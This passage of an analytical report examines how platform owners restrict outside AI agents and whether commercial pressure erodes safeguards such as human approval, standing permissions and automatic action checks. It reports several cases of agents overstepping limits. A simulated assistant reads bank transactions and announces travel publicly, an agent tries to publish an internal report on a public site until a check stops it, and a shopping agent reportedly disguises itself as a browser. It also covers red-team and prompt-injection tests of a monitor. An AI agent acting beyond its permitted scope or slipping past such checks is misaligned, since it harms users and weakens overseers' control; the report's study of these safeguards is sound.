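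In both designs, the outside agent can call a fixed action directly. For example, one model decides that a refund is due, and ordinary software then carries out the steps in a set order. This avoids running inference twice and lets the customer test the sequence in advance. Both designs differ from SAP's, though the evidence for this comes from launch announcements. Techzine does not compare the three companies' prices, and a platform owner can open every function and still charge a lot for each use.

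Salesforce is also less open with some of its data than Headless 360 suggests. It owns the workplace chat service Slack, and in May 2025 it changed Slack's terms to stop other companies from exporting messages in bulk or training language models on them. This hurt vendors of workplace search, which index everything a company has written so that an assistant can find it. Slack also limited commercial apps outside its marketplace to one request per minute for a channel's history, with up to 15 messages per request. At that rate, an app would need 46 days to read a million messages. The limit does not apply to apps that customers build for themselves.

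Slack's terms restrict copying, while Salesforce invites outside agents to act. SAP took almost the opposite position in the German case, saying that customers have enough ways to copy their data but that agents may act only through endorsed routes. A company that calls itself "open" may mean that customers can copy their data or that outside agents can act, so a buyer has to ask about both.

The security argument for Slack's limits is fairly good. A search vendor that stores many companies' messages is an attractive target for attackers, as Salesloft was a few months later. But Salesforce, which owns Slack, sells its own AI search of the same messages, so the question of whether competitors get access on equal terms applies here too.

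Microsoft is on both sides of the dispute. It is an outsider at SAP, where Forrester expects its Copilot for Finance to have to go through a Joule agent. It is also a platform owner, since many companies keep their email and documents in its systems. In Europe, Microsoft made commitments to settle a competition case about its Teams chat software. Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that these are binding for seven years, or ten for interoperability and data portability, and that a supervisor monitors compliance and mediates disputes. The commitments were not written for agents, but they show what a remedy could look like if a regulator found that a platform owner's rules for agents excluded rivals. A similar supervisor could check whether the terms are equal in practice.

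### Amazon and Perplexity

In the business disputes, the customer has a contract with the platform owner and usually owns the data. Shoppers have a weaker position, as Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity illustrates. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser, Comet, with a built-in agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account, compare products and buy them. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Comet falsely identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser and kept accessing the shop after Amazon had told Perplexity to stop.

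Perplexity argued that an agent working for a customer should be able to do whatever the customer can, and that Amazon wanted shoppers to keep seeing its advertisements. Amazon has its own shopping agents. One of them, Buy for Me, buys from other retailers' websites for customers, which makes it harder for Amazon to object to the practice in principle.

On 9 March 2026, Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found that Amazon was likely to show that Comet had entered accounts with the customers' authorisation but not Amazon's, and that American computer-crime law requires Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit appeals court put the injunction on hold later that month. Neither order is a final ruling. But in 2016 the same appeals court had decided that a company could not keep collecting data from Facebook accounts, even with the users' permission,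 once Facebook had told it to stop.

If Chesney's reasoning holds, agent (d) needs permission from both the manufacturer and the supplier to use the supplier's portal. Once the supplier had objected to agents, a clerk's valid password would not be enough. The supplier might object because agents overload the portal, or because clerks who use the portal themselves also see its offers. A court that asks only whether the supplier gave permission would not need to determine its reason for objecting.

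### Which deployers gain

Terms and legal concessions are documented, but the effects on deployers are mostly inferred because nobody has published a comparison of profits or costs before and after a platform owner restricted agents.

| Group | Likely gain | Likely loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of integrated suites | A charge on outside agents and an advantage for their own | Customers' trust | SAP's rules and metered gateway are documented; revenue and lost trust are inferred |
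| Large firms with broad internal systems | Agents that can finish more work inside the boundary | Higher costs if they prefer another vendor's agent | Inferred |
| Small firms that rent most of their software | Security work done by the vendor | Little bargaining power, and separate terms for each product | Inferred |
| Regulated firms | Ready-made logs and identity checks | Less predictable steps if a second model interprets requests | SAP's offer of logs is documented; the benefit is inferred |
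| Start-ups that use agents | Freedom to choose open platforms from the beginning | Few internal records for an agent to use | Inferred |
| Start-ups and rivals that sell agents | Customers looking for an alternative | Shorter contracts and higher access costs | Celonis's interim protection is documented; lost sales are inferred |

SAP's advantage comes as much from the breadth of its data as from its rules. Techzine, though critical of the policy, concedes that no other vendor connects finance, supply chains, purchasing, personnel and production so closely. In the *p*^*k* model, a customer with all of these in one suite has a high *p*, so its confined agents can complete long jobs. SAP would keep this advantage even if it admitted every agent, because the advantage depends on where customers keep their records.

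A large company that uses several vendors can at least bargain. It may have chosen Copilot for its staff, SAP for its ledger and ServiceNow for its approvals, and it now needs terms that let all three work together. Forrester advises SAP's customers to demand written answers from SAP's executives within 14 days and to include a cap on future prices in every renewal they sign in 2026. A company with a global SAP contract has some chance of getting both, but a manufacturer with 80 employees would probably get neither.

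Small firms also spread fixed costs over less work. If a gateway cost €20,000 a year to run and supervise, a company with 500,000 invoices would pay 4 cents for each, while one with 5,000 would pay €4, which could easily exceed what the agent saves. The small firm may be better off using the agent that comes with its accounting software. Someone else then secures and updates the product, which is the case SAP makes for its managed gateway. In exchange, the firm gives up the option of using a better agent from another supplier, and its vendor knows this.

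Confinement puts regulated firms at less of a competitive disadvantage, since a bank's rivals are mostly banks under the same rules. Reid and colleagues' consultations suggest that such firms already restrict their agents more than others do. A vendor's endorsed route could save them some work by supplying the records an auditor will ask for. However, a bank that must process every disputed charge identically has reason to prefer a fixed action it can call directly, such as those Salesforce and ServiceNow offer, over a route where a second model decides the steps.

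For companies that sell agents, the uncertainty may do more damage than any fee. Forrester advises SAP's customers not to sign third-party AI contracts of three years or more that depend on SAP data unless SAP has agreed to an exception in writing. It names products from Salesforce, Microsoft, ServiceNow, Workday and Celonis. Those companies can rely on other sales until the terms become clear, but a start-up whose only product is an invoice agent for SAP users may not survive that long, even if SAP eventually grants it access.

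The critics' advice to customers also indicates how strong SAP's position is. Forrester predicts that SAP will lose a decade of trust over the policy, and cites Microsoft's Internet Explorer and Twitter's API restrictions as cases where closing a platform pushed developers elsewhere. Yet Forrester tells SAP's customers not to migrate. Replacing the system that holds a company's accounts takes years, so a customer who distrusts SAP and hedges against it may still pay whatever the gateway costs in 2027.

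## Whether pressure to connect weakens safeguards

A platform owner can keep agents out of its software, but much of the pressure on a company is towards more access and fewer checks. Competitors' agents may do more, vendors may change their default settings, and employees get tired of approving requests. A confined agent could therefore become exposed without anyone deciding that it should.

### A test for erosion

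Safeguards weaken when an agent gains reach or autonomy and the checks on it don't improve enough to offset the added risk. Reid and colleagues similarly describe the general problem as whether an organisation's governance can keep pace with the complexity and scale of its agents' interactions. To test whether its safeguards have weakened, a company has to estimate how much harm gets past its checks. The expected harm per action is *h*(1 − *c*)*s*, where *h* is the share of actions that are harmful, *c* is the share of those that the checks catch, and *s* is the average damage from a harmful action they miss.

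Suppose agent (b) posts 1,000 invoices a month and gets 10 wrong. A clerk approves each posting and catches six of the mistakes, so four get through. The manufacturer then switches to a better model, which gets only three postings in 1,000 wrong in a trial, and stops requiring approval. The agent has gained autonomy, but the safeguard hasn't eroded, because three mistakes get through instead of four. If the manufacturer instead keeps the old model and the clerk starts approving postings without reading them, catching only two of the ten mistakes, eight get through. The safeguard has then eroded, even though the company's written policy is the same.

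More reach mainly raises *s*. If a mistaken payment does ten times as much harm as a mistaken ledger entry, the clerk would have to catch 96% of mistakes instead of 60% to keep the expected harm the same.

| Change at the manufacturer | What the agent gains | What happens to the checks | Erosion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk stops approving postings after a trial shows fewer errors | Autonomy | Fewer checks, but fewer errors to catch | No |
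| The clerk approves postings without reading them | Autonomy in practice | Weaker | Yes |
| A software update lets a read-only portal connector file disputes | Reach | Unchanged | Yes, unless the existing checks cover disputes |
| The company opens one portal through a gateway that allows only downloads | Reach | Stronger | Depends on what the gateway misses |

### Approval by habit

Coding agents provide the best data on how people approve requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* discusses an earlier figure, that Claude Code users approved 93% of its permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. If the two figures are comparable, refusals fell from 7% to 3%. People may have stopped reading the requests, or newer models may make fewer requests that deserve a refusal. Only the first would mean that the safeguard had weakened,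 and approval rates alone can't show which happened.

An experiment that Anthropic describes in the same article held the danger constant. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

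The testers had no code of their own to protect, so they may have been more careless than developers at work. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. The fall during a session is stronger evidence of habit than the low average, since both groups of testers worked under the same conditions.

Developers' own accounts are more flattering. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 48% of the 107 people who answered the permissions questions believed that they read requests carefully, though 34% said they had become less careful over time and 21% said they approved requests by default. In addition, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If they do check riskier requests more closely, an overall approval rate overstates how much safeguards have weakened, because most of the careless approvals would be for harmless commands.

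People also approve too much for reasons other than repetition. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond its task, including reading bank transactions and announcing publicly that the user was travelling. One group decided whether to approve each action. A second group saw only the 10 actions that a model had not already allowed, and a third set its own rules in advance. Whenever the assistant asked for permission, all three groups saw the same description of the action.

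| Group | Average requests per person | Excess actions approved when the assistant asked |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| Model handles some actions | 10.0 | 46% |
| Own rules set in advance | 10.9 | 67% |

The study took about 11 minutes, so fatigue probably explains little of this. Some excess actions looked helpful, and 30 of the 34 people in the first group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. The second group had far fewer requests than the first but was no more likely to refuse the excess ones. This weakens the argument that a company can restore careful review by cutting the number of requests.

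The third group's result needs more caution. People who had forbidden a kind of action never received requests for it, so those who did receive requests may have been more permissive. But when Yan counted every excess action, including those that the rules allowed or blocked automatically, 60% ran in the third group, compared with 40% in the first. Yan also added participants to the third group after random assignment ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

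A similar trend appears over months of use. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, people with 750 sessions let Claude Code run without approvals about twice as often as new users. Anthropic interprets this as a gradual build-up of trust, but adds that the product required approval by default, so some users may just have been changing it to the setting they wanted. The data also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was an unusually heavy user and may have been more permissive from the start.

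### Permissions that accumulate

A user who tires of permission requests can tell the agent to stop asking about a whole class of commands. That permission outlasts the task that prompted it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* observes that "always allow" choices silently widen what an agent can do without a check.

Anthropic's article reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule allowing some commands in advance. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, which must slow because at that rate everyone would have such a rule within a year. Most of the rules were very broad. Many allowed any Python program, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether.

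*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weak human review contributed to the harm in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command without making clear how it would affect the files. Some reports fell into both groups. These figures don't measure how risky automatic approval is, because the reports leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong. If a quarter of all sessions run without checks, one would expect many accidents to happen in them even if the checks made no difference.

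People don't grant broad permission in every setting. The third group in Yan's study wrote 140 rules before the simulated day began, and chose "ask me" for 114 of them and "allow" for only 10. Broad permissions may instead accumulate when people click through repeated requests during the day. This suggests that the manufacturer should have an administrator set the invoice agent's standing permissions, because a clerk has a reason to make them too broad during the month-end rush.

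### Changes in defaults

Many users never change default settings, so a vendor can alter the supervision of many agents at once by changing a default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users who tired of Claude Code's approval requests could either use a sandbox, which takes work to maintain, or turn off all the requests, which is unsafe in most situations.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made a third option, auto mode, the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans. A separate automatic check reviews each action, blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and lets the rest run. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic announced in October that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. Cursor, a rival coding tool, has built a similar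 automatic review. Gomes and McPeak give the same reason for it in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*: people stop reading carefully after enough requests.

This change increases autonomy, but on Anthropic's figures it doesn't weaken safeguards. In the experiment, the automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) and missed 116, while the testers missed 910. An agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before more got through than under human review. Keeping human review alongside the automatic check would have added little, since the testers caught only six commands that the check missed.

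Data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have given the agent different work. The comparison also excludes unflagged sessions, so it doesn't give the overall rate of harm in either mode.

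Anthropic sells the product and designed most of these tests, although it also brought in outsiders. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the automatic check and recommended improvements. The share of Apollo's attacks that the check missed then fell from 12% to 7%. In a test by another company, Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode.

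An automatic check of commands may not work as well for invoices. A command that deletes a database looks dangerous, but approving a bill for 120 pumps looks normal unless the reviewer knows that only 100 arrived. A clerk who was in the warehouse might know that, but a model that sees only the ledger would not. Auto mode also replaces an average reviewer, so a company whose staff read every request could be worse off with it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

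Auto mode is stricter in one respect than what it replaces. It sets aside users' broadest standing permissions, which would otherwise let commands skip the check, and it never approves sending secrets or private code to an outside destination. In an example from Anthropic's own staff, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the check stopped it. The new default therefore loosens control over agents' autonomy while tightening control over their reach. This is what one would expect if limits on autonomy exist because agents are unreliable and limits on reach exist because of outside threats.

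Defaults for connections matter more to confinement, and vendors publish less about them. If a vendor turned on its software suite's link to an outside service for every customer, thousands of agents would immediately gain access to that service. Anthropic's change shows how much effect a default can have, but it doesn't establish that vendors are opening suite connections in this way. The stricter settings of Lockdown Mode remain optional.

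### Pressure from competitors

Companies have a commercial reason to loosen their controls on agents if doing so gets more work done. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode propose about 25% more code changes. The figure may overstate the benefit, because teams that adopt a new mode early were probably already more enthusiastic about agents, and more proposals don't necessarily mean more finished work. Even so, managers who see a competitor make this gain are unlikely to wait for a controlled trial before trying to match it.

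Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) describes the contest among companies that make agents. In it, James Everingham of the start-up Guild.ai warned that agents will use all the access they have to reach a goal, "whether it's right or wrong". The experts Axios interviewed advised companies to keep using agents but limit the agents' tools and data.

Competition can also push companies towards tighter controls. Anthropic's announcement of auto mode also reported that 5.8% of attacks in the Trajectory Labs test succeeded against a rival product, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic review. A vendor that advertises such a comparison expects some buyers to choose the safer product. Pressure to loosen controls doesn't always succeed either, since SAP restricted agents while rivals were pressing it by opening their platforms.

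The evidence on whether competition weakens safeguards is mostly about companies' motives. Stronger evidence would be cases where companies gave an agent more access soon after a competitor did, without improving their checks. Higher output from auto mode explains why a company might do this, but the same product also comes with a check that performed better than people.

### Unapproved agents

Employees can bypass the official boundary by using another agent. OpenClaw, an open-source agent first called Clawdbot, can run on an employee's computer. Okta says it can run commands, open files, move data between applications and keep a long-term memory. Suppose the manufacturer's official agent is (b), which can't open supplier portals, so a buyer installs OpenClaw on a work laptop and logs it in to the portals and the mailbox. The company now has something like agent (d) without any of the company's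 checks, and its records show only (b).

Survey data suggest that restrictions cause some unapproved use of AI tools, though convenience matters more. Among the office workers in Okta's survey who had used an AI tool without approval, 80% said that their own account was easier to use, and 78% said that their team already used the tool and considered it normal. Fewer said that the approval process was too slow or difficult (57%) or that approved tools didn't meet their needs (49%). Only 6% said they did it because they didn't know they needed approval. Since 52% of the workers surveyed had used an unapproved tool, about a quarter of all respondents had done so at least partly because approved tools didn't meet their needs.

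That quarter is the best available estimate of how often an inadequate official tool leads people to use unapproved ones, but it isn't limited to agents. An approved tool can also fall short for reasons other than confinement, such as an older model. The risk seems serious, since over 20% of those who used unapproved tools had entered login credentials and 28% had entered banking or payment information.

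Companies may also be losing track of what their staff use. Sivesind (2026), in *Your Organization's AI Trust Infrastructure Is Failing, Survey Says*, summarises a survey of 750 business leaders by AvePoint, which sells data-governance software. The share of organisations that couldn't detect unapproved AI tools rose from 6.3% to 17.6% in a year, and over 21% couldn't detect unapproved agents. The rise could mean that detection has become harder, or that leaders are more willing to admit an existing weakness. Most executives in Okta's survey were confident that they could see such tools, so many leaders may have been overconfident to begin with.

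### Evidence of tightening

Companies have responded to OpenClaw mostly by restricting it. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, reports that Meta and other large technology companies banned it after security flaws were discovered. Okta shows administrators how to block sign-ins from any computer where they detect OpenClaw. Token Security, a vendor quoted by SecurityBrief UK, says it can find the agent on company machines and recommends offering staff an approved alternative. Forrester gives similar advice in *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data*, arguing that enthusiasts will experiment whatever the company tells them. None of these sources reports how many employees stopped using OpenClaw after a ban.

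Official projects have slowed too. In AvePoint's survey, nearly nine in ten organisations had delayed AI deployments, by almost six months on average, over data security and governance concerns. Most companies in Sinch's survey had withdrawn a customer-facing agent after launch, and fewer of VentureBeat's respondents were allowing or planning unreviewed changes in August than in July. OpenAI's approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* includes containing models in sandboxed environments during research. The company ended live internet access in frontier training after an incident in September 2026, and IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports that the restriction will last until safeguards improve enough to justify broader access.

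These are different kinds of tightening. A delayed project leaves no agent running, and a withdrawn customer agent may never have had outside access. OpenAI's restriction does reduce reach, but it applies to the company's training runs, not to its customers' agents. Even so, the examples together make it hard to argue that pressure always weakens safeguards.

### Steady loosening, cycles or a split

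If pressure to connect steadily loosened safeguards, companies would keep giving agents more access and autonomy while the remaining checks got weaker. Users' approval habits and the standing permissions in Claude Code come closest to this pattern. But Anthropic responded to both, at least for coding, with an automatic check that caught many more dangerous commands.

In a cycle, a company would loosen its controls, have an incident, tighten them, and then loosen them again. The bans on OpenClaw, the withdrawn agents and OpenAI's restriction are all examples of tightening. They don't yet show companies loosening controls again, so they could be part of a cycle or a permanent retreat. A company that withdrew a customer agent might relaunch it with better safeguards, relaunch it unchanged, or give up on it.

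The evidence better supports a split between official and unofficial use, particularly for reach. Approval for official deployments takes months, many workers find the process too slow, and about half have used an unapproved tool at some point. On this account, a survey of company policy would show agents becoming more restricted while a survey of employees at the same company would show more outside access, and both could be right.

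The split may not last, because unofficial use can change official policy. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because constant requests were pushing its engineers towards switching off the checks entirely. Auto mode officially gave the engineers some of the freedom they were already taking, but added a check that has since blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. The manufacturer could respond similarly to the buyer who uses OpenClaw by giving the official agent read-only access to two or three portals.

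The evidence therefore favours a split on reach, and on autonomy it favours a decline in human attention that vendors have partly offset. The evidence for the split relies heavily on surveys by companies that sell controls. Okta's figures on unapproved use come from a single survey, so they don't show whether the split is growing.

### What measuring the same firms again would add

Surveys that question different companies each time can hide changes in individual companies' policies. Suppose surveys in January and July each find that 30 of 100 companies let agents make unreviewed changes. The results would be the same whether those companies had kept their policies throughout or had all tightened them after an incident while an equal number of others loosened theirs. The second case would be strong evidence of cycles.

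Usage logs are more reliable than executives' answers, but they have a similar gap. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, an average of fewer than two sessions each, which is too few to follow how one person's habits change. The sessions also don't show whether a person's employer has changed its rules, or whether that person uses a different agent at home.

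A better study would return to the same companies every few months and record, for each agent:

- which systems it can read and write to, and who governs them;
- which actions need approval, and how many planted harmful requests the reviewers catch;
- harmful actions per 1,000 tasks, and their cost;
- what unapproved agents the company finds on its computers;
- when and why each permission changed.

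The planted requests would measure *c* directly, and the harmful actions and their cost would help estimate *h* and *s*. The dates would establish the order of events, which current data can't do. If controls usually tightened after an incident and loosened again a few quarters later, that would be a cycle. If unapproved use rose after a company restricted its official agent, the restriction would be a more likely cause than convenience. And if companies removed approvals without first testing the new model, they would be using the improvement in models as an excuse.

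Anthropic's change of default offers a partial substitute. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for Team customers, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. Researchers with access to both groups' records could compare how harmful actions, outside connections and standing permissions changed in each group after that date. They should compare changes rather than levels because Enterprise customers tend to be larger. They should also include every customer whose default changed, even those who turned auto mode off, because those companies may already have been the most careful.
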